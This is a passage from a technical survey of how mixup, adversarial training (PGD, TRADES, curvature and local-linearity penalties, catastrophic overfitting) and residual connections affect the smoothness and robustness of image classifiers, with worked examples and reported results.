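The optimal mixup classifier also has a predictable margin. Suppose a point lies on one or more segments between training examples. The classifier assigns it to class A if each of those segments has an end in A and the point is nearer to that end whenever the other end belongs to a different class. Such a point can be as far from A as half the distance between A and the nearest other class. No classifier can give both examples in the closest opposing pair a larger margin, because the boundary has to cross the segment between them. A straight boundary often has to pass closer to the data than this. But the theorem of Chidambaram and colleagues covers only points on the segments, and only a classifier that minimises the mixup loss perfectly.

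For some linear models, mixup brings no advantage. Chidambaram and colleagues considered n training inputs drawn from a single spherical Gaussian distribution with d features. If d exceeds 10n ln n + n − 1, mixup and standard training by gradient descent find the same boundary with probability at least 1 − 2/n. With 100 examples, the probability is at least 98% once there are more than about 4,700 features.

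Oh and Yun (2023), in *Provable Benefit of Mixup for Finding Optimal Decision Boundaries*, studied the opposite regime, with many examples and few features, and proved that mixup can have a very large advantage. In their model, the two classes are equally common and follow Gaussian distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ/κ. A larger constant κ makes the classes overlap less. The boundary with the lowest possible test error is a flat surface perpendicular to Σ⁻¹μ. Oh and Yun asked how many examples logistic regression needs to learn a boundary with nearly this orientation.

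| Training method | Examples needed as κ grows | Boundary reached with enough data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | At least exponential in κ | The optimal one |
| Mixup | Proportional to κ² is enough | The optimal one |
| Mixing by masks | A number independent of κ is enough | In general, a different one |

Standard training suffers from what the paper calls the "curse of separability". When the classes are far apart, many boundaries separate the training set perfectly, and few examples lie close enough to the optimal boundary to identify it. Gradient descent then converges to the boundary with the largest margin on the training set, whose direction is close to μ instead of Σ⁻¹μ. Mixup places blends of opposite classes in the empty space between them. Its soft labels also stop the weights from growing with κ, which accounts for the difference from standard training in the proof.

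A numerical example shows how much the advantage improves accuracy. Let μ = (1, 1) and let Σ be diagonal with entries 2 and 0.5. The second feature is less noisy, so the optimal classifier gives it four times the weight of the first. A classifier that uses μ as its weight vector weights them equally, and its boundary is off by 31 degrees. At κ = 2, the optimal classifier has a test error of 1.3% and the misdirected one has 3.7%. At κ = 4, the errors are 0.08% and 0.57%. As the classes separate, the optimal boundary becomes harder to find, but missing it adds less error in absolute terms. The exponential gap concerns the boundary's direction and overstates the difference in accuracy.

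Some variants of mixup combine images with masks instead of averaging them. CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion to the patch's area. In Oh and Yun's model, masking creates points far from the line through the two class means, so a small dataset is enough to determine every weight. But these weights can be wrong, because for large κ they depend only on μ and not on the noise in Σ. If each feature in the numerical example comes at random from one parent or the other, the classifier weights the two features equally, which puts it 31 degrees from the optimum. Oh and Yun pointed out that this does not contradict the success of CutMix on photographs, where the distortion may be small or even useful.

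### Mixing hidden states instead of inputs

Label conflict arises partly because training can't move the inputs that mixup averages. *Manifold Mixup* (Verma, Lamb and colleagues, 2018) proposed averaging the network's hidden states, which training can rearrange. For each batch, the method picks a layer at random, runs two sets of examples up to that layer, averages their hidden states and labels with the same mixing weight, and runs the rest of the network on the averaged states. The gradient of the loss updates the layers both before and after the mixing point. If the chosen layer is the input, the method is ordinary mixup.

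Suppose mixing one pair of examples produces a hidden state labelled half red and half blue, while mixing another pair produces the same state labelled 95% blue. No function can fit both labels, but the earlier layers can move the four examples so that the two blends no longer coincide. Verma and colleagues showed that with three classes and a two-dimensional hidden layer, the network can avoid such conflicts by mapping all examples of each class to its own corner of a triangle. Each point inside the triangle is then a blend of the corners in exactly one proportion, so it has only one label, and a linear function can compute that label.

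In general, a hidden layer with h dimensions is enough for a perfect fit to c classes if h ≥ c − 1. The proof assumes that the earlier layers can place each example anywhere in the hidden layer, and that the loss is zero whenever prediction and label agree, which is not true of cross-entropy with mixed labels. The examples of one class can then vary only in h − c + 1 directions, which do not affect the output. Verma and colleagues called this loss of variation "flattening". The term describes how the hidden states of a class are distributed, and is unrelated to whether the decision boundary in the input space is flat.

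The singular values of each class's hidden states measure flattening because they show how far the states spread in each of a set of perpendicular directions. On MNIST, the sum of all but the largest singular value in the first hidden layer was 78.7 with standard training, 66.9 with mixup and 41.0 with manifold mixup. Dropout and weight decay barely changed this sum.

Manifold mixup also improved accuracy. On CIFAR-10, an 18-layer residual network had an error rate of 4.83% with standard training, 3.82% with mixup and 2.95% with manifold mixup. When Verma and colleagues blocked the gradient at the mixing layer, so that the earlier layers could not adapt to the blends, the error rose to 4.33%. This supports their explanation, although blocking the gradient also gives those layers fewer updates.

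Another of their comparisons fits the explanation less well. In longer runs on CIFAR-10, mixing only after the second group of layers gave 95.2% accuracy, no better than the 95.3% without mixing. Mixing only the inputs gave 96.7%, and choosing at random among the input and the first two groups gave 97.2%. If mixing helped mainly by resolving label conflict in the hidden states, mixing at the deeper layer alone should have improved accuracy.

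### What two-dimensional plots show about the boundary

All three works show pictures of decision boundaries only for toy datasets with two input features, and they differ on whether mixing makes a boundary flatter.

Verma and colleagues found that standard training produced an irregular boundary on a dataset of interleaved spirals, while manifold mixup produced a smoother one. Chidambaram and colleagues trained on two interleaved half-moons with a gap between them. Standard training produced an almost straight boundary that depended only on the horizontal coordinate, while mixup produced a strongly curved one that followed the shape of the moons. Oh and Yun found a similar result with two classes whose best boundary is a sine wave. When the classes were well separated, standard training produced a nearly straight line, but mixup recovered the wave with a slightly smaller amplitude.

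Mixup may pull the boundary towards the middle of the gap between the classes. This would remove unnecessary wiggles where the standard boundary is irregular, and add curvature where the gap is curved. If "smoother decision boundaries" means boundaries with lower curvature, the claim that mixup produces them fails even on some of the toy data that researchers have used to illustrate its benefits.

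For photographs, Oh and Yun measured the boundary's distance from the data rather than its shape. They trained VGG19 and ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and used the PGD attack to estimate how large a perturbation was needed to reach the boundary. Mixup networks tended to have boundaries farther from the data than standard networks did, with CutMix in between. Such an attack can only overestimate the distance to the nearest boundary point, so part of the difference could come from PGD searching less effectively on the mixup networks.

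### Resistance to one-step attacks only

Verma and colleagues also tested their networks against FGSM, the one-step attack. The table gives accuracy on the attacked images. The figures for adversarial training come from earlier work.

| Dataset | Standard | Mixup | Manifold mixup | Adversarial training with 7-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36.3% | 71.5% | 77.5% | 56.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | – | 40.7% | 45.0% | – |
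| SVHN (house numbers) | 21.5% | 57.0% | 65.9% | 72.8% |

The wide lead that both kinds of mixup appear to have over adversarial training on CIFAR-10 is misleading. Verma and colleagues did not state the attack radius, and they found that manifold mixup did not significantly improve robustness to PGD. Similarly, in the original mixup experiments on ImageNet, a ten-step attack on the network itself removed nearly all of the benefit seen with one step.

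One possible cause is gradient masking, where a defence leaves the network vulnerable but makes its gradients useless to an attacker. Verma and colleagues tested for it by running PGD for 200 steps with no limit on the size of the perturbation. Accuracy fell to 1% for mixup and 0% for manifold mixup, so the gradient signal was not completely lost. The test does not show whether a single gradient step finds the best nearby attack, but the gap between the FGSM and PGD results suggests that it often does not.

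The more basic reason is that mixup controls the network's output only along the segments between training examples. Adding a second feature to the two-point example from the previous section shows the problem. The training points are now at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and the logit gap is θx₁ + cx₂. Every blend has x₂ = 0, so the mixup loss does not depend on c. The optimal θ at α = 1 is 3.54. With this θ and c = 0, each point is a distance of 1 from the boundary. With c = 35.4, the mixup loss is the same, but the boundary is tilted and passes within 0.1 of both points. Chidambaram and colleagues noted that for linear models in general, any part of the weight vector at right angles to all the training inputs has no effect on the mixup loss.

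Image datasets contain enough examples that few directions escape the slope penalty R2 entirely, but the penalty is still weak in directions where the images vary little. The larger distances to the boundary that Oh and Yun report on CIFAR-10 are compatible with the poor results against PGD, since a boundary can move away from the data on average and still lie within the attack radius of most images.

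### Long training and strong mixing

A network's test accuracy can start to fall if it trains with mixup for too long. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Over-Training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization*, found this decline on several standard datasets, and smaller training sets made it worse. They attributed it to label noise, because the averaged label of a blend can differ from the label the blend should have. In a simplified regression model, they showed that mixup fits the clean pattern early in training and the noise later.

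Longer training does not always make mixup less accurate. On the full CIFAR-10 training set, Verma and colleagues reported an error of 3.82% for mixup at α = 1 after 1,200 passes and 3.25% in separate runs of 2,000 passes. The longer runs also kept the learning rate high for longer, so the difference cannot be attributed to the extra passes alone.

Strong mixing did clear damage on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. After 2,000 passes, the accuracy of a network without mixup was 55.5%.

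| α | Mixup | Manifold mixup |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56.5% | 58.7% |
| 0.5 | 55.5% | 57.2% |
| 1 | 52.7% | 56.8% |
| 2 | 44.2% | 48.1% |

At α = 2, both methods were much worse than no mixing, although manifold mixup did best at that value on CIFAR-10. These results do not distinguish label conflict from underfitting as the cause. Verma and colleagues suspected underfitting in ordinary mixup because its training loss fell more slowly. α needs tuning for each dataset.

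### Variants from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods change what gets mixed, or replace mixing altogether. *Mixup Regularization* (El-Laham, Dalmasso et al., 2025) combines the network's predictions for two inputs instead of the inputs themselves. In classification, this amounts to averaging the two sets of logits and comparing the result with the mixed label. The method creates no blended inputs that could coincide with a real example of another class. However, as in standard training, the loss depends only on the network's output at the training examples, so it does not directly constrain the function between them. For a linear classifier, mixing predictions is identical to mixing inputs, because the logits of an average are the average of the logits.

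El-Laham and colleagues tested classification on a two-dimensional dataset of three noisy concentric rings. Mixing two points on opposite sides of the outer ring, which has a radius of 2.5, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 gives a point on the middle ring that has the outer ring's label. All methods had similar accuracy with 100 training examples, though standard training was among the best and manifold mixup among the worst. Their other experiments were on regression with tabular data and stock prices, so their method's effect on image classifiers remains open.

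Moradi, Akbarinodehi and colleagues (2025), in *DReS*, argue that mixup can be too restrictive because it imposes a straight-line relationship between examples. Their regulariser draws a cubic spline, a smooth curve, through the inputs in a batch and evaluates the network at new points along it. It then fits a second spline to those outputs and evaluates that spline at the original inputs. The training loss compares both these reconstructed outputs and the network's direct outputs with the original labels. This penalises functions that oscillate between the sampled points, because their reconstructions are poor, but still allows gentle curves. The method never mixes labels, so it cannot create the conflicts that mixup does. But like mixup, it tests the function only along paths through the training data, so it offers no obvious protection in other directions.

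Distillation trains a small student network to match the predictions of a larger teacher. In *Beyond Dark Knowledge*, Medina, Honeine and colleagues (2026) gave mixed images to both networks, although the teacher had not been trained on any. They compared the teacher's prediction for each mixed image with the weighted average of its predictions for the two original images. The difference was so large that the teacher's lack of training on mixed images dominated the signal it gave the student. The student still became more linear between examples than its teacher. Across CIFAR and ImageNet, its accuracy improved and its overconfidence fell by an order of magnitude relative to the baseline.

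## How adversarial training flattens the function around each example

Adversarial training controls a network's output in every direction around each training example, but only out to a small distance, whereas mixup controls it along the lines between examples. The effect of adversarial training therefore depends on how the loss behaves inside that small region and how thoroughly the training attack searches it.

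### The min-max objective and the training loop

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues formulated adversarial training as the problem

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the network's weights and δ for the perturbation. The inner maximum is the highest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause at one example. The outer minimum picks the weights that make this worst-case loss small on average. If the inner maximum at an example is below ln 2, or about 0.69, no allowed perturbation can change a correct prediction there, because the correct class always keeps more than half of the probability.

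Finding the exact maximum for a deep network is intractable, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with PGD. For the ℓ∞ norm, one training step works as follows:

1. Move each image in the batch to a random point within the radius ε.
2. Run a fixed number of PGD steps from there. Each one changes every pixel by α in the direction of the gradient's sign, then clips it to within ε of its original value and to the legal pixel range.
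3. Update the weights by an ordinary gradient step on the loss at the perturbed images, holding the perturbations fixed.

Step 3 holds the worst perturbation fixed, even though it changes with the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this for continuously differentiable functions and exact maximisers. ReLU networks trained with PGD meet neither condition, but Mądry and colleagues found that the adversarial loss still fell steadily during training.

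Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 used ε = 8 on the pixel scale of 0 to 255, with seven steps of size 2, so each weight update took eight gradient computations instead of one. The trained network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. On MNIST, with ε = 0.3 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 89.3% under 100 steps of PGD with 20 random starts, while a single FGSM step cut a standard network's accuracy to 6.4%.

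A function can be flat around every example and still have a complicated decision boundary. Mądry and colleagues illustrated this with points that a straight line can separate, although no straight line can separate the ℓ∞ boxes of radius ε around them. A robust boundary has to bend around the boxes. Their experiments are consistent with this. Small networks that learned MNIST by standard training predicted one class for every image when trained against PGD, and larger networks reached a lower adversarial loss.

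### Slope and curvature in the worst-case loss

Write ℓ(x) for the loss at an example. A second-order Taylor expansion of the inner maximum gives

max ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of [ δᵀ∇ℓ(x) + ½ δᵀ∇²ℓ(x)δ ].

Without the curvature term, the maximum is ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖\*, where ‖·‖\* is the dual norm: the largest value that δᵀ∇ℓ(x) can take when δ has length 1. For an ℓ∞ attack, the dual norm is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, and the perturbation that attains the maximum is the FGSM step. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual. Putting this first-order perturbation δ₁ back into the curvature term gives

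max ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖\* + ½ δ₁ᵀ∇²ℓ(x)δ₁.

Adversarial training therefore penalises the slope of the loss at each example and, to second order, its upward curvature in the direction of the attack. With two classes, labels 0 and 1 and a logit gap f, the Hessian of the loss is

∇²ℓ = p(1 − p)∇f∇fᵀ + (p − y)∇²f,

where p is the predicted probability of class 1. The loss can thus curve for two separate reasons. Cross-entropy is a curved function of the logit gap, and the logit gap may itself be a curved function of the input.

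For a linear classifier, the attack's effect on the score can be computed exactly. The earlier classifier, with w = (3, 4) and b = −5, gives the input (2, 0), which belongs to the first class, a signed score of 1. The signed score is positive when the prediction is correct. The loss falls whenever the signed score rises, so the worst perturbation is the one that reduces the score most, by ε‖w‖\*. The table gives the result for ε = 0.1.

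| Quantity | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack |
|---|---|---|
| Dual norm of w | 7 | 5 |
| Signed score after the attack | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Loss before the attack | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| Loss plus the slope term | 0.502 | 0.448 |
| Loss plus the slope and curvature terms | 0.550 | 0.472 |
| Exact loss after the attack | 0.554 | 0.474 |

The slope term accounts for most of the increase in loss. Most of the rest comes from the curvature of cross-entropy, since the logit gap has no curvature here.

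The exact formula also shows that adversarial training does not always make a classifier less steep. Doubling the weights and the bias doubles the signed score to 2 and the ℓ∞ reduction to 1.4, which leaves an attacked score of 0.6. The steeper classifier therefore has a lower adversarial loss, 0.437 instead of 0.554. At ε = 0.2, however, the attack can cross the boundary. The attacked score is −0.4, and doubling the weights and the bias raises the loss from 0.913 to 1.171. In a linear classifier, shrinking the weights and the bias together lowers the adversarial loss only on examples closer to the boundary than ε.

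Adversarial training changes the direction of the boundary, even in the earlier two-feature example, where mixup had no effect on it. That example has training points (−1, 0) and (1, 0) and logit gap θx₁ + cx₂, and mixup left c unconstrained. An ℓ∞ attack can change x₂, and it lowers the signed score at both points to θ − ε(θ + |c|). The adversarial loss is therefore lowest at c = 0. With ε = 0.1, θ = 3.54 and c = 35.4, the attack makes both predictions wrong, with a signed score of −0.35, compared with 3.19 when c = 0.

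### Orienting the boundary and smoothing the function

Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, interpreted the two terms of the first-order expansion as having different effects. The ordinary loss ℓ(x) orients the decision boundary to separate the classes, while the slope term ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖\* smooths the function by lowering its local Lipschitz constant near the data. Training against an ℓ∞ attack smooths more strongly than training against an ℓ2 attack of the same radius, because its slope term uses the gradient's ℓ1 norm, which is never smaller than the ℓ2 norm used for an ℓ2 attack.

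The division is useful but inexact, because a penalty on steepness can change a boundary's orientation as well as smooth the function that defines it. In the two-feature example, the ordinary loss does not constrain c, and the slope term alone turns the boundary upright.

Helland and VanHoudnos also tested how much of the benefit the expansion captures. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for 15 passes, some against actual attacks with ε = 8/255 and others with penalties on derivatives at the training points. Networks with standard training lost all their accuracy under small perturbations. Networks trained with the penalties were more robust than those, but less robust than networks trained against FGSM or PGD, and they had the lowest accuracy on unaltered images. Helland and VanHoudnos tried only one weight for each penalty, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap. A gap is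 also likely because derivatives at a single point are a poor guide to the loss a distance ε away if the function bends in between.

### TRADES separates accuracy from stability

Ordinary adversarial training uses one loss for two purposes, since it asks the network to give the correct label at the perturbed image. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the purposes apart. Their starting point is an exact identity:

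robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary. Their method, TRADES, replaces each part with a differentiable loss and minimises

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x′)).

Here f(x) stands for the network's predicted probabilities. The added term compares the network's predictions for x and x′ without using the label, so it also works on unlabelled images. Its gradient is zero at x′ = x, where the predictions agree, so the training attack has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the image.

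In the published code, as Helland and VanHoudnos point out, the stability term is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With two classes, its leading term in the worst direction is

½ε² p(1 − p)‖∇f(x)‖\*²,

where f is again the logit gap. Apart from a constant, this has the same form as the term R2 in the expansion of mixup. The difference is in the direction. R2 measures the slope towards other training inputs, whereas TRADES looks for the steepest direction within the radius, whether or not the data vary along it.

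A network can be stable without being accurate. When Helland and VanHoudnos gave the stability term a weight of 10,000, the network predicted "ship" for every image, so no attack could change its prediction. At ordinary weights, the term improves robustness. In Zhang, Xing and colleagues' ResNet-18 experiments on CIFAR-10, raising the weight 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 26.5% to 50.6% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images. A larger network reached 56.6% under twenty-step PGD at ε = 0.031, compared with 47.0% for Mądry and colleagues' model.

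### Penalising curvature without an attack

The expansion suggests that low curvature may be part of the reason adversarial training works, but it could also be a side effect. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) tried to distinguish these possibilities by producing low curvature without adversarial training.

Training standard ResNet-18 networks further on adversarial examples sharply reduced the eigenvalues of the Hessian of the loss with respect to the input. It also nearly closed the gap between accuracy under weak attacks and accuracy under strong ones. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 4, the original network kept 38.0% accuracy under FGSM but 0.2% under twenty-step PGD. After the further training, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. If the loss is almost linear within the radius ε, a single gradient step finds nearly the worst perturbation.

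Their theory concerns the shortest ℓ2 perturbation that causes a mistake when the loss is exactly quadratic near the example. Let c be the rise in loss needed for a mistake, g the gradient of the loss and ν the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian. If g points in the direction of largest curvature, the length of that perturbation is

(‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1).

For c = 1 and ‖g‖ = 1, the length approaches 1 as ν approaches zero, and is 0.5 at ν = 4 and 0.33 at ν = 12. Upward curvature therefore brings misclassified points closer to the example if the slope stays the same. In general, the formula gives only a lower bound on the length. The average cosine between the gradient and the direction of largest curvature was 0.43 in the standard CIFAR-10 network and 0.90 after adversarial training, so the bound is tighter for the robust network.

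A classifier with low curvature is still vulnerable if its slope is steep. At zero curvature, the shortest adversarial perturbation has length c/‖g‖, which can be arbitrarily small. The logistic regression that FGSM easily defeated was vulnerable for this reason.

The curvature penalty, called CURE, is

‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²,

where z is a vector of length 1 along the sign of the gradient and h is a fixed distance. It penalises any change in the gradient over a short move in a direction that tends to have high curvature. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues applied it to standard networks for 20 further passes over CIFAR-10 and tested them with twenty-step PGD at ε = 8.

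| Network | Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18 | Curvature penalty | 81.2% | 36.3% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| Wide residual network | Standard | 94.6% | 0.0% |
| Wide residual network | Curvature penalty | 83.1% | 41.4% |
| Wide residual network | Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |

The robustness appears to be real. For the wide network, 100 steps of PGD reduced the figure only to 41.1%, and a gradient-free attack left it at 44.5%. These results are strong evidence that low curvature is not merely correlated with robustness.

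The penalty fell 4 to 7 percentage points short of adversarial training, even though it produced Hessian eigenvalues very similar to those of an adversarially fine-tuned network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested higher-order effects or poorly chosen settings as possible reasons. The experiment does not separate the effect of curvature from that of slope, because the penalty does not divide by the length of the gradient and a network can reduce it just by becoming less steep.

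Changing the network's activation function can also lower curvature. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that activations with low curvature largely prevent robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images declines as adversarial training continues.

### Penalising departures from a straight line

CURE samples the change in the gradient at one nearby point. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, instead searched the whole region for the point where a linear approximation of the loss is worst. Their measure of local linearity is

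γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δᵀ∇ℓ(x)|.

An allowed perturbation δ can therefore change the loss by at most |δᵀ∇ℓ(x)| + γ(ε, x). To reduce this bound, local linearity regularisation (LLR) adds two penalties to the ordinary loss, λγ(ε, x) and μ|δᵀ∇ℓ(x)|, with the second evaluated at the perturbation where the linear approximation is least accurate. LLR still runs an inner search to find that perturbation, using a few steps of gradient ascent, but the search maximises the error of the linear approximation instead of the loss.

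A short calculation shows how closely this resembles TRADES. For two classes, the approximation error, before taking its absolute value, is

KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ)) + (p − y)(f(x + δ) − f(x) − δᵀ∇f(x)).

If the logit gap is linear within the radius, the second part is zero and γ equals the worst-case KL divergence that TRADES penalises. In the example with w = (3, 4), both are 0.053 for the ℓ∞ attack. A nearly linear loss therefore usually requires stable predictions, which helps explain why γ works as a penalty by itself. Qin and colleagues proved a related result, that γ limits the slope term when their quadratic approximation of the loss is accurate.

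The comparison covered four methods on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, all using the same wide residual network with a smooth activation. The strong attack ran 200 steps from each of 20 random starts and targeted each wrong class in turn.

| Training | Unaltered images | Twenty-step attack | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 85.1% | 56.8% | 48.8% |
| TRADES | 87.4% | 51.6% | 49.5% |
| Curvature penalty | 84.3% | 48.6% | 45.4% |
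| LLR | 86.8% | 54.2% | 51.1% |

Adversarial training ranked first against the weaker attack but third against the stronger one. Its accuracy was 8 points lower against the stronger attack, compared with a drop of 2 or 3 points for the other methods. Even PGD training may therefore leave some curvature in the loss that causes a short search to miss the worst perturbations.

On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, LLR with two inner steps reached 47.0% robust accuracy, while adversarial training with 30 steps reached 39.7%. On the same hardware, LLR took 7 hours to train, compared with 36 for adversarial training. These accuracies come from only 1,000 test images. At ε = 16/255, LLR had no advantage. Its robust accuracy was 6.1%, compared with 6.3% for a published adversarially trained network, and it was much less accurate on unaltered images.

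When Qin and colleagues also removed the explicit slope penalty, robust accuracy under the strong attack fell from 51.1% to 49.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.0% to 41.3% on ImageNet. Local linearity thus accounts for most of the robustness in these experiments, but the slope has a separate effect, as the theory predicts. This does not explain why about half of the CIFAR-10 test images remain vulnerable. An almost linear loss makes the worst perturbation easy to find, but it does not guarantee that the boundary lies outside the radius.

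### How one-step training hides the boundary

PGD takes a lot of compute, whereas FGSM would find the worst perturbation in one step if the loss were linear. But training on FGSM examples can destroy the linearity that FGSM relies on. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained this way at large perturbation radii had no robustness to PGD. At smaller radii, the loss was often linear enough for FGSM to work.

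Qin and colleagues trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and measured how the outcome depends on the number of PGD steps during training.

| PGD steps in training | Unaltered images | Strong attack | Typical size of γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.4% | 0.0% | About 10 |
| 2 | 83.7% | 0.0% | About 10 |
| 4 | 87.7% | 45.9% | About 0.1 |
| 8 | 87.2% | 46.0% | About 0.1 |
| 16 | 86.8% | 46.1% | About 0.1 |

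The change between two and four steps is abrupt, and further steps have almost no effect. The non-linearity γ falls by a factor of about 100 over the same range.

A loss with a hump shows what goes wrong. Suppose that, at a fraction t of the way along the FGSM step, the loss is

0.1 + 8t(1 − t).

FGSM goes straight to t = 1, where the loss is 0.1, the same as at the unaltered image. Because this loss is so low, training barely changes the weights in response. An attack that takes smaller steps stops at t = 0.5, where the loss is 2.1 and the correct class has a probability of only 12%. The network is therefore not flat within the radius, even though the loss is low at the one point FGSM tests.

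This is how gradient masking arises in one-step training. The LLR penalty would easily detect the hump, because extrapolating from the slope at t = 0 gives a loss of 8.1 at t = 1, which is off by 8. LLR with two inner steps reached 44.5% accuracy under the strong attack, compared with 0% for two-step adversarial training. But LLR with one inner step reached only 1.6%, so a penalty on non-linearity also needs an adequate search for the points where the loss is non-linear.

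When this failure happens suddenly, it is called catastrophic overfitting. In *SORA* (2026)'s description, robustness to multi-step attacks falls to 0% within a few epochs, or passes over the training data, while robustness to FGSM rises quickly. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked it in a ResNet-18 trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Within 100 batches, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the training attack's direction and the PGD direction dropped from 0.82 to 0.00, so FGSM no longer gave a useful attack direction.

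A short PGD attack can also miss the collapse. In Pan's measurements, robust accuracy under three steps of size 2/255 rose to 86% while ten-step PGD was breaking the network. The only early sign was a gradual fall in the cosine over the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse, which measurements taken once per epoch would not show.

### Preventing the collapse

Several remedies directly target the bends in the loss. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) penalizes the error of a linear approximation to the loss during one-step training. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) focuses on "abnormal" adversarial examples, for which the attack step goes over the hump and lowers the loss instead of raising it. A few such examples appear before the collapse, and penalizing them prevented the collapse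 in the experiments.

Random starts are a simpler remedy. *SORA* credits Wong and colleagues (2020) with showing that they can prevent catastrophic overfitting in FGSM training, and later work used larger noise. However, in a CIFAR-10 control experiment in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), FGSM with random starts still collapsed on one of three runs. The paper links the collapse to gradients that become concentrated in a few input features. The FGSM step moves every pixel by the same amount, however small its gradient. The paper proposes a step based on a different norm, which moves pixels with larger gradients further. This method reached 49.6% under AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks.

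To find the cause of the collapse, Pan interpolated from a running average of past weights to the collapsed weights. This changed the one-step training loss by at most 7.5%, but removed 69% to 77% of the accuracy under ten-step PGD. Minimising this loss therefore does almost nothing to move the weights back towards the average. This fits the local-linearity account, since a loss computed at one perturbed point per image can stay constant while humps grow elsewhere within the radius.

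Pan's explanation for how the weights get there is less certain. It assumes that they drift randomly, with no preferred direction, so averaging cancels the drift. Pan acknowledges that this assumption fails for plain FGSM training, the case that the detailed measurements cover, and that resetting the weights to their average does not work there. The reset worked with a different objective that also penalises differences between the logits for clean and perturbed images. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs with that objective collapsed without resets, but none of the four runs with resets did, and their average AutoAttack accuracy was 50.5%. Deciding when to reset still requires a ten-step PGD test on held-out images after every epoch, because the one-step loss can't be used to predict a collapse.

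## How residual connections affect the learned function

Unlike mixup and adversarial training, which change the loss, a residual connection changes the architecture, so it can affect smoothness only through the functions that training tends to produce. The most detailed theory of this effect covers networks so wide that training barely changes their weights. It predicts that residual networks learn smoother functions, by an amount that depends on one constant in the design.

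### What the identity path guarantees

A simple residual block turns its input x into

x + αVφ(Wx),

where W and V are weight matrices and φ is an activation function such as ReLU. The constant α, which has nothing to do with mixup's α, sets the strength of the second term, the residual branch. A plain network has no separate x term and passes on only the output of the branch.

The block's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs, is

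I + αJ, with J = V·D·W,

where D is a diagonal matrix of the activation's slopes. Let s be the spectral norm of J, the largest factor by which J can stretch a vector. The triangle inequality then limits how much one block can stretch or shrink a small change in its input. The factor is at most 1 + αs and at least 1 − αs (or zero, if αs exceeds 1). For a plain block with the same J, the factor is at most s and can be zero.

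By the chain rule, these factors multiply over a stack of blocks. The table gives the limits for 20 blocks with s = 0.5.

| Network | Smallest possible factor | Largest possible factor |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0.00000095 |
| Residual, α = 1 | 0.00000095 | 3,325 |
| Residual, α = 0.1 | 0.36 | 2.65 |

At α = 0.1, every small change in the input keeps roughly its original size through all 20 blocks. At α = 1, the limits are so wide that they guarantee almost nothing. Both extremes are possible. Each block multiplies changes by 1.5 if every J is half the identity matrix, and halves them if every J is minus half the identity. If each branch instead adds a vector at right angles to the change and half as long, the change grows by a factor of √1.25 per block, or 9.3 over all 20 blocks.

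The identity path therefore preserves the signal, which matters for training, but does not limit steepness. *Why Do Deep Residual Networks Generalize Better than Deep Feedforward Networks?* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work in which gradients shrank with depth much more slowly in residual networks than in plain ones. The plain network has the lower upper bound on steepness whenever s is at most 1. The residual network's bound can be lower only if s is greater than 1 and α is less than 1 − 1/s.

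### The neural tangent kernel

Bounds on Jacobians apply to every function a network could compute, but identifying the one it learns requires knowing how each training step changes the output at inputs other than the training example.

Suppose a network has the output f(x) and weights θ, and the loss on example i is ½(f(x_i) − y_i)². A gradient step with learning rate η changes the weights by −η(f(x_i) − y_i)∇_θ f(x_i). To first order, the output at any other input x then changes by

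−η(f(x_i) − y_i) · Θ(x, x_i), where Θ(x, x′) = ∇_θ f(x)·∇_θ f(x′).

The neural tangent kernel (NTK), Θ, measures how much training on one input changes the output at another. For a linear model w·x, the gradient with respect to w is x, so the kernel is x·x′.

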